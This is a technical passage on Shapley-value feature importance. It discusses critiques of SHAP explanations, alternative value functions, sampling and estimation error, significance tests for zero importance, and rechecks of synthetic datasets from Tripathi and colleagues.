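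In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) analyze a classifier with four features. It outputs 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The prediction to explain is the output 0 for the case $(0,0,0,0)$.

When no feature values are known, the average output is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac38 = \tfrac{3}{16}$, because $x_1$ is 0 half the time and exactly one of the other three is 1 with probability 3/8. Learning that $x_1 = 0$ doubles this to 3/8, so $X_1$ adds 3/16 when it enters first. If we know that one or two of the other features are 0, exactly one of the three is 1 with probability 1/2, so learning that $x_1 = 0$ raises the average output from 1/4 to 1/2. If we know that all three are 0, the output is always 0 and $X_1$ adds nothing.

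For $X_2$, by contrast, the direction of the effect depends on which features are already known. Learning $x_2 = 0$ before any other feature raises the average output from 3/16 to 1/4. If we already know that the other three features are all 0, the output depends entirely on $x_2$, and learning $x_2 = 0$ lowers the average from 1/2 to 0.

| Features already known | $X_1$ adds | $X_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|
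| 0 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| 1 (average) | 0.250 | 0.042 |
| 2 (average) | 0.250 | −0.083 |
| 3 | 0.000 | −0.500 |
| Mean (SHAP value) | 0.172 | −0.120 |

By symmetry, $X_3$ and $X_4$ have the same SHAP value as $X_2$. The four SHAP values sum to $-3/16$, which is this prediction minus the average prediction. The SHAP value of $X_1$ is the largest in magnitude.

Marques-Silva and Huang define an explanation as a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction. Each explanation amounts to a rule, and a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one such rule and irrelevant otherwise. Here the only rule is "if $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all 0, predict 0", which holds for either value of $x_1$, so $X_1$ is irrelevant. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of changes that would flip the prediction. Changing $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$ alone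 flips it, so no minimal set includes $x_1$.

They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 99.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero SHAP score for at least one prediction, and in 61.7% an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in only 1.9% of the functions, and for only 1,664 of more than a million predictions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features from four upwards, by adding more features like $X_2$ to the example above.

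### Relevance to a prediction and weight in $\eta$

These results do not show that features with zero weight get nonzero SHAP values. Suppose the labels follow the four-feature function exactly, so that $\eta$ is the function itself. Then $\eta$ depends on $X_1$, because the case $(0,0,0,1)$ has label 1 and changing $x_1$ gives label 0. If a user discarded $X_1$ because it was irrelevant to one prediction, the lowest possible error rate would rise from 0 to 3/16, the same as for always predicting 0.

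The aggregate SHAP values give no reason to discard it. Averaged over all 16 cases, they are 0.188 for $X_1$ and 0.094 for each of the other three features.

More generally, a feature that the model ignores always gets a score of zero in these classifiers, because their features are independent. The 99.7% figure counts features that the model uses for some cases but does not need for the case being explained. This can happen even with a simple rule such as "positive if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1". If $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, then $x_1$ alone guarantees a negative prediction and $x_2$ is irrelevant, although the model still needs $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$.

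The reverse finding, a relevant feature with a score of zero, also concerns single predictions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a classifier that outputs $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$. For the case $(1,1,1)$, $X_1$ is relevant because "$x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1" is a minimal rule, but its SHAP value is zero because its contributions cancel, as in the earlier two-coin table. Every combination of values can occur in these classifiers, so by the theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a feature can score zero in every case only if the model ignores it.

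The dispute depends on what it means for a feature to have no influence on a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promised that such a feature would get a contribution of zero. This holds if "no influence" means that the model's output never changes with the feature, but not if it means that the feature is missing from every minimal rule for one prediction. The rule-based meaning is useful to a loan applicant who wants to know what would reverse a rejection, and who would be misled by a large SHAP value for a feature that could not help. The first meaning is much more relevant to someone who wants to drop columns from a table.

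The criticism has met objections. Huang and Marques-Silva report that NeurIPS rejected the "refutation" paper in 2023, and they recommend that readers look at the public reviews. In the later *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) answer two possible criticisms: that their examples are rare and somewhat artificial, and that they treat class labels as numbers. They reply with models that have numerical outputs. In the simplest, the output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it is $1 - 6\alpha$ if $x_2 = 0$ and $1 + 2\alpha$ if $x_2 = 1$. At $(1,1)$, the value of $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, but the SHAP values are zero for $X_1$ and $\alpha$ for $X_2$, and $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large.

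This answers the objection about class labels, but it does not make the examples more like feature selection. The model uses both features, and the aggregate SHAP values over its four cases are $\alpha$ for $X_1$ and $2\alpha$ for $X_2$.

### Changing the value function

The same three researchers later concluded that the fault lies with the value function and not with Shapley's formula. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, propose several replacements. The main one gives a coalition the worth 1 if its current values guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise:

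$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every input that agrees with } x \text{ on } S \text{ gets the same prediction as } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Adding a feature to a coalition can change the coalition's value from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so contributions cannot cancel. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's score is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant in their sense. In the four-feature example, a coalition has value 1 only if it contains $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$. These three features each get a score of 1/3, and $X_1$ gets zero.

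For some classes of logical circuits, ordinary SHAP values take polynomial time to compute, but Létoffé and colleagues show that the new scores are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for them exists unless P = NP. They also propose a value function that is faster to compute, the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features outside $S$ vary. In a test on six small decision trees, the standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in between 4 and 15 cases per tree, out of 16 or 24. A version using the faster function never did. This is not guaranteed in general, because with two classes, using the function amounts to computing ordinary SHAP scores for the same classifier, apart from a possible change of sign.

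For a model that outputs probabilities, the user must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. With a threshold of zero, even a tiny effect on the output can make a feature relevant. With a larger threshold, a feature that changes the probability only slightly may be irrelevant everywhere, even though $\eta$ depends on it.

The new value function makes little difference to which features can be discarded. Suppose every combination of values is possible and any change in the output counts. If the model uses a feature at all, then in some case changing that feature alone changes the output. The feature is relevant in that case and gets a positive score there under $v_a$. The new score, averaged over all cases, is therefore zero only for features that the model ignores. The same is true of the ordinary interventional score when every combination is possible.

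## Estimating the scores from a finite sample

With a known distribution or a known model, we can compute a Shapley value exactly. With a dataset, the estimate can be wrong for three reasons:

- Too few coalitions: the formula averages over all coalitions, and the software evaluates only some of them.
- Too few data: the value of each coalition comes from a sample, which contains chance patterns.
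- Imperfect models: the classifier fitted for a coalition is not the best one its features allow.

*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) proves that the error of its estimator is the sum of the error from sampling coalitions and the error from sampling data, plus a remainder that becomes negligible in large samples. More computing time reduces only the error from sampling coalitions.

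### Sampling orders of entry

For tables with ten or more features, Tripathi and colleagues adapt a sampling algorithm by Castro, Gómez and Tejada:

1. Compute the training error with no features, store it, and set a running total of zero for each feature.
2. Draw one of the $n!$ orders of the features at random, all with equal probability.
3. Go through the order one feature at a time. Look up the value of the coalition in front of the feature, and the value of that coalition with the feature added. If either value is not in the store, solve its linear program and store the result.
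4. Add the difference between the two values to the feature's running total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $R$ orders, then divide each total by $R$.

Storing each coalition's value reduces computation without affecting accuracy. An order of 20 features passes through 21 coalitions, and every order shares the empty and full ones. A hundred orders therefore need at most 1,902 linear programs, compared with more than a million for the exact calculation.

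The estimates are unbiased. They always sum to $v(N)$ because the contributions in each order sum to $v(N)$. If $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$'s contribution over all orders, the standard error of its estimate is $\sigma_j/\sqrt{R}$, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. Covert and colleagues prove that the variance falls at the same rate in their sampler for SAGE values. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates.

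The proxy $X_2$ from the classification game, in the table with three noise columns, shows how large the error can be. $X_2$ adds 0.48 if it enters before $X_1$ and nothing otherwise, so the mean and standard deviation of its contribution are both 0.24. The standard error is 0.024 with 100 sampled orders, which is 10% of the score, and falls to 3.2% of the score with 1,000. Tripathi and colleagues report similar errors for real datasets small enough that the scores can be computed exactly. Over ten trials, the error was between 0.5% and 10% with 100 orders, and at most 4% with 1,000.

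They consider 100 orders sufficient because their rule uses only the sign of SVEA, the feature's share of the training error, and the sign did not change in their experiments. Whether the sign is stable depends on how close the Shapley value is to the cut-off $c/n$. The estimate for $X_2$ falls on the wrong side of 0.2 in about 4% of runs. In the table with three noise columns, the three screening tests each have a Shapley value of 0.171, and the cut-off is 0.167. For any one of these tests, the sign is wrong about 39% of the time with 100 orders and about 19% of the time with 1,000.

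In a population game, pure noise is a null player. It adds nothing in any order of the features, so its estimated score is exactly zero even if only one order is sampled. A nonzero estimate must therefore come from the data or the models, not from sampling orders.

### Changing selections on the Heart data

Tripathi and colleagues ran their method five times on the Heart dataset, which has 270 patients and 13 features. The set of features with negative SVEA was $\{3,9,12,13\}$ in two runs and $\{9,12,13\}$, $\{3,11,12,13\}$ and $\{3,12,13\}$ in one run each. Only features 12 and 13 were in every set. Five runs with a regularised classifier gave three different sets.

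Tripathi and colleagues think the sampled orders are the likely cause. But each trial also used a new split into training and test data, so the results can't show whether the cause was the sampled orders or the change in training sample. Calculating the scores exactly would distinguish the two, and this is feasible because 13 features give only 8,192 coalitions and a linear program with at most 270 cases is small.

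The computation was exact for the Thyroid and Pima diabetes datasets, which have five and eight features. On each dataset, the rule selected the same single feature in all five trials. This fits their explanation but does not confirm it, because a feature that scores far above the rest would also be selected again when the training sample changed.

### Credit for noise in the training error

Because the classification game is monotonic, chance patterns in the sample can raise a noise column's score above zero but never push it below zero, so its average score is positive.

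Suppose half of $m$ training cases are positive, and we add a column of fair coin flips unrelated to the label. Heads comes up $a$ times among the positive cases and $b$ times among the negative ones. If $a$ is larger, the best classifier predicts $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails, and if $b$ is larger, it does the reverse. Its hinge loss is $1 - 2|a-b|/m$, compared with 1 without the column, so the column lowers the loss unless $a = b$. The average reduction is about $0.8/\sqrt m$, which is 0.13 with 36 cases, 0.08 with 100 and 0.025 with 1,000.

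The gain can be exactly zero under the hinge loss. If 65% of the labels are positive and the sample is large, positive cases are the majority among both heads and tails, so the coin doesn't reduce the loss. In the values that Tripathi and colleagues print for the Titanic dataset, the first feature adds nothing to three of the four coalitions it can join.

Such ties become very unlikely once a coalition contains a continuous feature that the classifier uses. Adding a continuous noise column will then almost certainly lower the loss at least slightly, unless that classifier already separates the data perfectly. Since no contribution is negative, one positive contribution makes the Shapley value positive. A noise column's score on training data is therefore almost always above zero.

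For log loss we can say how large the score is. Suppose a logistic regression model is correctly specified, which means that the logarithm of the odds really is a linear function of the features. Wilks' theorem, a classical result about comparing a model with a larger one that contains it, then applies to the gain from a noise column. In large samples,

$$2m\,\big[L(S) - L(S\cup\{j\})\big] \sim \chi^2_1,$$

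where $L$ is the mean log loss on the training data and $\chi^2_1$ is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. That distribution has mean 1, so the column lowers the mean log loss by $1/(2m)$ on average. If the model is correctly specified for every coalition, every contribution has this mean. The Shapley weights sum to one, so the Shapley value has it too.

With 100 examples, the average credit for a noise column is 0.005, which is small next to the 0.063 for the coin that moves $\eta$ between 0.6 and 0.9 in the population game. But with many noise columns, the largest gain can be well above the average. If we fit a model to each of 100 noise columns alone, using 1,000 examples, the average gain is 0.0005, but the largest is typically about 0.0036. A feature with a true value of 0.002 would usually rank below at least one noise column. If we keep only a fixed number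 of top-ranked features, this error can exclude a feature on which $\eta$ depends.

### Held-out loss and negative contributions

Evaluating each classifier on cases it was not trained on removes the one-sided advantage. In the logistic model, a noise column's fitted weight differs from zero only by chance, which raises the expected log loss on new cases by about $1/(2m)$. The column's average contribution changes from $+1/(2m)$ on the training data to $-1/(2m)$ on new data.

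Zero is then a natural cut-off, as it was for the validation scores of Cohen and colleagues, but a noise column can still exceed it by luck. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be independent standard normal variables that represent the chance association between column and label in $m$ training cases and $m'$ test cases. The column's contribution to one coalition is approximately

$$\frac{Z_1 Z_2}{\sqrt{m\,m'}} - \frac{Z_1^2}{2m}.$$

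It is positive when $Z_2/Z_1$ exceeds $\tfrac12\sqrt{m'/m}$. This happens about 35% of the time when the training and test sets are equally large, and 25% of the time when the test set is four times as large as the training set. Keeping every feature that improves the held-out loss would therefore retain a large fraction of the noise features.

The same penalty applies to useful features. A feature that could lower the log loss by less than $1/(2m)$ will on average raise it, because the error in estimating its weight adds more loss than the feature can remove. A feature can therefore have a negative held-out score even when $\eta$ depends on it.

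Imperfect models also introduce error. A fitted classifier's expected loss on new cases is at least the minimum that its features allow, so held-out loss tends to undervalue every coalition. A contribution is the difference between two such values, so it can be too high or too low. If the learner handles $S \cup \{j\}$ much worse than $S$, feature $j$ gets too little credit. If adding $j$ makes the task easier for the learner, for example by supplying a squared term that the learner cannot compute, $j$ gets too much credit.

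SHAP values that use conditional averages have a related problem, because we must estimate those averages from data. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits the resulting error into observation bias, which comes from having too few cases, and structural bias, which comes from false assumptions about the distribution. For example, if a value of an ignored feature occurs only once in the sample, observation bias can give that feature as much credit as one the model uses. Averaging over similar cases, or assuming that the features are independent, reduces this bias but can introduce structural bias when the features depend on one another.

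### Confidence intervals from small subsamples

Tripathi and colleagues try to make their selection less dependent on the particular sample by computing confidence intervals for SVEA. They split the dataset into separate subsamples of $6n$ examples, following a rule of thumb for training classifiers, and compute every feature's SVEA in each subsample. They average the results in groups of 30 subsamples, which makes the group averages roughly normal, and compute a $t$-interval from these averages.

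With six features, each subsample has only 36 examples. The interval therefore covers the expected SVEA in a training sample of 36, which can differ a lot from the SVEA in the population game. More data increases the number of subsamples but not their size, so the interval narrows without moving towards the population value.

When the column of coin flips is the only feature, it removes an average of 0.132 of the hinge loss in samples of 36 cases with balanced labels. With a million cases, an interval computed this way for that contribution would narrow around 0.132, even though the population value is zero.

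Averaged over features, the SVEAs in a subsample tend to be too low. They sum to the training error of the classifier with all features. That classifier fits the chance patterns in its 36 examples, so its expected training error is below the lowest hinge loss that a linear classifier can achieve in the population. Since the rule selects features with negative SVEA, this bias tends to make it select too many, although an individual feature's score can be too high.

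Tripathi and colleagues present the intervals as covering the population value. In their plots for three real datasets and one synthetic dataset with six features, the intervals split the features into a group above zero and a group below. This is good evidence that the signs are reproducible at the chosen subsample size, but intervals for the population score would need subsamples that grow with the dataset, or a method that corrects for the fitting.

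### Intervals for the population score

Covert and colleagues compute intervals for SAGE values as their sampler runs. The model stays fixed, and the intervals measure how far the estimates still are from the values the sampler would converge to. They would shrink towards zero width in a long enough run even if the model was trained on a tiny dataset, so they do not include the uncertainty about $\eta$.

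Williamson and Feng, also in 2020, estimated the Shapley values of the population game itself. Their method can measure performance by accuracy, explained variance or the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

Williamson and Feng sample coalitions instead of orders, with probabilities that favour very small and very large coalitions. For each sampled coalition, they use cross-fitting, which means they split the data into parts, train a flexible model on all parts but one, measure performance on the part left out, and average over the parts. They then estimate the Shapley values by solving a weighted least-squares regression for the additive scores that best reproduce the coalition values. The estimated scores can be negative, although the population scores cannot. They report that the negative estimates they see are close to zero,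 with intervals that include zero.

If the number of sampled coalitions is $\gamma$ times the number of examples, the variance of the estimates is approximately

$$\frac1m\Big(V_{\text{data}} + \frac{1}{\gamma}V_{\text{coalitions}}\Big).$$

Sampling many more coalitions than this soon stops helping, because it does not reduce the first term. Many draws also repeat the same coalitions, so the method needed models for only 119 different coalitions on hospital records from 4,000 intensive-care stays with 37 features.

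The intervals are valid in large samples if the error of each coalition's model, relative to the best predictor for that coalition, falls faster than $m^{-1/4}$. At exactly that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Flexible learners do not always converge fast enough when there are many features.

Williamson and Feng tested the method on simulated data with 200 features and a numerical outcome. Three features determined the outcome, four were correlated with those three, and 193 were pure noise. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of several sample sizes between 500 and 4,000. The coverage of the 95% intervals rose towards 95% as the samples grew. A separate test for nonzero scores falsely detected a noise feature at about the intended rate and nearly always detected the three direct features. It rarely detected the four correlated ones. The strongest of these has a true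 score of 0.04, while the direct features have scores between 0.19 and 0.29. Because 0.04 is still above zero, a more powerful test would detect this feature more often, and someone who kept every detected feature would then keep a proxy with zero weight.

In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) construct intervals for the mean absolute and the mean squared SHAP value. They use interventional SHAP values of the true regression function, which is $\eta$ when the label is coded as 0 or 1, so their target is the aggregate SHAP value that a perfect model would have.

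Computing the average from a fitted model gives valid intervals only if the model's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt m$, which is generally impossible. Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the estimated $\eta$, so that small errors in either cancel to first order. The calculation uses pairs of cases because an interventional SHAP value combines known features from one case with missing features from another.

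The absolute value needs extra care because it has a kink at zero, and many cases may have SHAP values at or near zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|u|$ with the smooth function $|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$, which almost equals $|u|$ except close to zero. They increase $\beta$ with the sample size so that the difference disappears. This method requires more accurate SHAP estimates than the mean square does, and a condition on how many cases have SHAP values that are very small but not zero.

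They also assume that mixing the features of two cases always produces a combination that could occur. This assumption excludes examples like the nine-cell grid, where the model's outputs for impossible combinations hid its dependence on a feature. Together with the theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues on the extended support, it implies that the aggregate score of $\eta$ is zero exactly when $\eta$ does not depend on the feature. Proxies therefore also get zero, unlike in the population games that divide a loss.

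### Testing for a score of exactly zero

The intervals of Whitehouse and colleagues are easiest to justify for features with positive scores, but we need to recognise a score of zero to discard a feature. Scores cannot be negative, so zero is at the edge of the possible values, where the usual normal approximation fails.

Suppose a feature's effect is $\theta$, its importance is $\theta^2$, and our estimate $\hat\theta$ has a normal error with standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$. If $\theta$ is not zero, the error of $\hat\theta^2$ is approximately normal in large samples, with standard deviation $2|\theta|/\sqrt m$. This approximation fails at $\theta = 0$, where the formula gives a standard deviation of zero. The error is then $\hat\theta^2$ itself, which is never negative and has a size of about $1/m$.

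If we ignore this and use the interval $\hat\theta^2 \pm 1.96 \times 2|\hat\theta|/\sqrt m$, we exclude zero only when $|\hat\theta|$ is more than 3.92 standard errors from zero. For a feature with no effect, this happens in 0.01% of samples instead of the intended 5%. The interval therefore has low power. An ordinary test of $\theta$ would detect a true effect of three standard errors 85% of the time, but this interval would exclude zero only 18% of the time.

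Williamson and Feng's estimator has the opposite problem, because its test rejects too often when a feature's score is zero. For such a feature, the part of the variance that comes from the data vanishes in their formula, and only the part from sampling coalitions remains. The calculated uncertainty therefore shrinks as we sample more coalitions. To prevent this, they split the data. On one part, they estimate the score plus the performance of a model without features. They then subtract an estimate of that model's performance from the other part. The two estimates have separate errors, which keep the variance above zero. The added noise makes the test valid but less sensitive. Their test also allows a tolerance $\delta$, so the user can test whether the score exceeds a small amount instead of zero.

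Whitehouse and colleagues handle the problem by setting a fixed positive lower bound on the estimated variance. The interval then covers the true score at least as often as intended, but it can be much wider than necessary for features with scores near zero. They leave open how to test feature relevance in fully nonparametric settings.

Asking about a trained model instead avoids some of these difficulties. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) treats the SHAP values of independent test cases as a sample. It regresses the outcome on all features' SHAP values and tests whether removing one feature's values worsens the fit. If the model has fitted a noise feature in its training data, that feature's SHAP values should not help predict new outcomes, so the test can expose the overfitting. However, the test cannot detect a feature that the model ignores, even if $\eta$ depends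 on it.

In *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026) provide a valid test of whether a feature has zero importance in the population. They mainly study which patient characteristics change the effect of a treatment, but they explain that the method extends to ordinary prediction by replacing the treatment effect with the outcome.

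Morzywołek and colleagues measure importance with a function that gives each person a signed Shapley value, computed with conditional averages. Squaring these values or taking their absolute values would make zero the lowest possible value, but estimates of the signed values can err in either direction. They smooth the function by replacing each person's value with a weighted average over similar people. For suitable weights, including the common Gaussian ones, the smoothed function is zero everywhere only if the original is. They then compare the overall size of the smoothed estimate with a threshold from the bootstrap, which approximates chance variation by resampling the data.

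The treatment version assumes that every type of patient has a reasonable chance of receiving either treatment. Both versions assume that products of certain model errors shrink faster than $1/\sqrt m$. In simulations with five characteristics and between 250 and 2,000 people, the test kept false rejections near the intended rate. Its power was low in small samples and considerably higher in larger ones. Sampling 40 orders worked about as well as computing the Shapley values exactly.

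Morzywołek and colleagues mention that contributions could in theory cancel and hide an important feature, which they consider unlikely. For an exact zero at every point, cancellation is in fact impossible. In the prediction version, let $\phi_j(x)$ be the conditional SHAP value of $\eta$ and $w(S)$ the Shapley weights. Multiplying by $\eta$ and averaging over cases gives

$$E[\phi_j(X)\,\eta(X)] = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} w(S)\; E\Big[\big(\eta_{S\cup\{j\}} - \eta_S\big)^2\Big].$$

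If $\phi_j$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero. Every term on the right must also be zero, so the feature adds nothing to any coalition.

The test therefore checks whether a feature is a null player in the population game. With enough data, it will reject the null hypothesis for every proxy, so a rejection does not show that $\eta$ depends on the feature. In the simulations of Morzywołek and colleagues, for example, a characteristic with no direct influence on the treatment effect still has a nonzero Shapley function when the characteristics are correlated. A rejection would show that $\eta$ depends on the feature for the interventional score of Whitehouse and colleagues, but there is still no fully nonparametric test for that score.

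## Simulations in which the optimal classifier is known

In a simulation, researchers choose the distribution themselves, so they know $\eta$ and can check a score against it feature by feature. Tripathi and colleagues did this with five synthetic datasets, which they call SD1 to SD5. Within each class, the features follow a normal distribution, and both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The log-odds of the positive label are then a linear function of the features, with weights

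$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means. A feature has zero weight in $\eta$ exactly when its entry in $w$ is zero. Equal class means are not enough for this, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ mixes correlated features.

### Datasets with pure noise

In SD1 to SD4, the rule of keeping the features with negative SVEA gives the right answer.

| Dataset | Cases | Features with weight | Their SVEA | Each zero-weight feature's SVEA |
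|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1 | 1,000 | 1 | −0.073 | 0.494 |
| SD2 | 3,000 | 1, 4 | −0.093, −0.028 | 0.196 |
| SD3 | 3,000 | 1, 3, 6 | −0.098, −0.026, −0.085 | 0.131 |
| SD4 | 35,000 | 1, 3, 6 | −0.018, −0.054, −0.013 | 0.166 |

SD2 has five independent features, all with variance 10. The class means are $\pm2$ for feature 1 and $\pm1.8$ for feature 4, and the other three features have the same mean in both classes. A linear classifier reached a test accuracy of 0.715 with feature 1 alone, 0.69 with feature 4 alone, 0.818 with both and 0.82 with all five. Two standard selection methods, recursive feature elimination and ReliefF, also picked features 1 and 4, so this was not a difficult test.

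We can check the reported scores against theory. Suppose the classes are equally likely, and let $d$ be half the distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations along the best direction. The lowest error rate is $\Phi(-d)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The lowest hinge loss of a linear classifier is $\Phi(k)$, where $k$ solves $\Phi'(k) = d\,\Phi(k)$. For SD2, $d$ is 0.851, which gives an error rate of 19.7% and a hinge loss of 0.467. The reported SVEAs should sum to this hinge loss, and their sum is 0.468.

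The success in SD2 depends on the noise columns, as it did for the three screening tests. The two signal features have Shapley values of about 0.29 and 0.22. Without the noise columns, the cut-off would be about 0.49, and both features would have positive SVEA.

### Rechecking SD4

SD4 has six features. Features 1, 3 and 6 have class means of $\pm2$, $\pm2.15$ and $\pm2.05$, each have a variance of 5, and are positively correlated with one another. Features 2, 4 and 5 have the same mean in both classes and standard deviations of only 0.03 to 0.045. Tripathi and colleagues drew nested samples of 500 to 35,000 cases.

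With 2,000 or more cases, the signs of the SVEAs match $\eta$ in every sample. With 500 cases, only feature 3 has a negative SVEA. Features 1 and 6 have SVEAs of 0.010 and 0.004, so the rule would have dropped two of the three features that the optimal classifier uses.

Several printed details of SD4 do not fit together:

- The printed formula for $\eta$ gives feature 6 a weight of 2.82. Recomputing the weights gives 0.537, 0.651 and 0.280 for features 1, 3 and 6, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.
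- The recipe makes 65% of the labels positive. The no-feature error $c$ would then be 0.70, and no SVEA could exceed $0.70/6 = 0.117$, because Shapley values in this game are never negative. The reported 0.166 requires almost perfectly balanced classes.
- The recipe implies an optimal accuracy of about 0.89 with balanced classes, and a hinge loss of 0.27. The tables give 0.824 and 0.41. Variances near 10 instead of 5 for the signal features would come close to both figures.

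None of this changes which features have nonzero weight. Features 2, 4 and 5 are uncorrelated with the rest and have equal class means, so their weights are zero regardless of the variances and class shares.

All the zero-weight features in SD1 to SD4 are pure noise, but a small change to SD4 shows what would happen with a proxy. Under the printed covariances and balanced classes, feature 6 adds only 0.011 to the value of features 1 and 3 together, yet its Shapley value is 0.222. If we move its class means from $\pm2.05$ to $\pm1.61$, its weight in $\eta$ becomes zero, but its Shapley value falls only to 0.16. This is close to the cut-off of 0.167, so its SVEA in a sample could easily be positive or negative.

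### Do fitted classifiers use the noise columns?

Tripathi and colleagues also use SD4 to argue that ordinary classifiers make avoidable errors because they depend on features that the Bayes classifier ignores. They trained linear classifiers with the hinge, logistic and exponential losses, and all of them had nonzero coefficients on features 2, 4 and 5. In the support vector machine trained on 35,000 cases, feature 5 had the largest coefficient.

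A coefficient shows how much the score changes when a feature changes by one unit, but feature 5 never changes by close to one unit. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation within a class gives that feature's typical effect on the score.

| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Typical effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.418 | 2.236 | 0.935 |
| 2 (noise) | 0.448 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
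| 3 | 0.496 | 2.236 | 1.108 |
| 4 (noise) | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 5 (noise) | 0.496 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.363 | 2.236 | 0.811 |

The largest effect of a noise feature is 2.7% of the smallest effect of a signal feature. Chance would produce large coefficients on columns that vary little, because those coefficients are estimated less precisely. A feature with a standard deviation 70 times smaller has a coefficient about 70 times more uncertain.

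The figure of 2.7% is the lowest across the sample sizes, and with 2,000 cases it is 12%. Even then, the noise columns would lower the support vector machine's accuracy by only about 0.0003, or one case in the test set of 5,000. The argument has more support under the exponential loss. With 2,000 cases, that classifier's noise effect is 29% of its weakest signal effect, which would lower accuracy by about 0.0017, close to the reported gap of 0.0016 from the Bayes classifier.

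We can learn little about noise columns from the other gaps, which range from 0 to 0.0142 across the three losses and six sample sizes. A single accuracy measured on 5,000 cases has a standard error of 0.0054. Comparing two classifiers is more precise because both use the same test cases, but if they disagree on 100 cases, chance still produces a typical difference of 10 cases, or 0.002. For samples of 2,000 or more, every gap is 0.0032 or less, and the gaps do not shrink steadily as the sample grows. The support vector machine matches the Bayes classifier's accuracy exactly with 10,000 training cases but classifies 12 fewer test cases correctly with 20,000.

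The gap of 0.0142 for the support vector machine trained on 500 cases is too large to attribute to test noise. The noise columns explain almost none of it, because their effect on the score is only 3% of the effect of the weakest signal feature. The gap more likely comes from errors in the intercept and in the weights of the three signal features.

A direct test of whether noise columns raise the error rate would train each classifier with and without them. SD1 and SD2 include this comparison for the support vector machine. Removing the noise columns did not improve its accuracy, which went from 0.855 to 0.85 in SD1 and from 0.82 to 0.818 in SD2. The experiments of Nilsson and colleagues showed that noise columns can raise the error rate in small samples, but SD4 is weak evidence of this effect.

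### SD5, where every feature has weight

Tripathi and colleagues use SD5 to show that the scores stabilize as the sample grows. SD5 has seven features and balanced classes. The class means are far apart for features 1, 4 and 7, almost equal for features 3, 5 and 6, and exactly equal for feature 2. Many of the features are correlated. Tripathi and colleagues do not give the weights in $\eta$, but we can compute them from the means and covariances.

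| Feature | Weight in $\eta$ | Shapley value | SVEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.2460 | −0.104 |
| 2 | −0.07 | 0.0008 | 0.141 |
| 3 | −0.19 | 0.0066 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.2968 | −0.155 |
| 5 | −0.16 | 0.0144 | 0.128 |
| 6 | −0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.141 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.3929 | −0.251 |

The scores are for 35,000 cases. Every feature in SD5 has nonzero weight, yet four of the seven have positive SVEA. This contradicts the general claim that a positive SVEA identifies features missing from the Bayes classifier, and Tripathi and colleagues generated the data themselves. The printed details are in doubt for SD4 but not for SD5, where the reported SVEAs sum to 0.035, close to the hinge loss of 0.037 that the recipe implies.

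The weights are also large enough to matter. Increasing feature 3 by one standard deviation, with the other features held fixed, divides the odds of a positive label by about three. Removing features 2, 3, 5 and 6 raises the lowest possible error rate by about a third, from 1.4% to 1.9%.

These features matter because of their correlations. Feature 3 carries almost no information about the label by itself, but it is correlated with feature 7 within each class. The optimal classifier uses it to remove some of the noise in feature 7, which explains its negative weight. Feature 2 has exactly the same distribution in both classes, so it is a suppressor in the strict sense.

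The low Shapley values of these features are not only due to chance patterns. The value for feature 2 stays between 0.0006 and 0.0009 as the sample grows from 500 to 35,000 cases, whereas a value due to chance would shrink towards zero. In SD4, by contrast, the three noise features have the same SVEA to five decimal places in the largest sample, as expected if their Shapley values were practically zero. Comparing feature 2 with known noise might therefore have shown that it carries signal, which the sign of its SVEA does not show.

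### A proxy for two bits

In their classification experiment, Fryer and colleagues simulate Ma and Tourani's example, in which $Q$ is a proxy for two bits and $\eta$ depends only on the imperfect copies $A$ and $B$.

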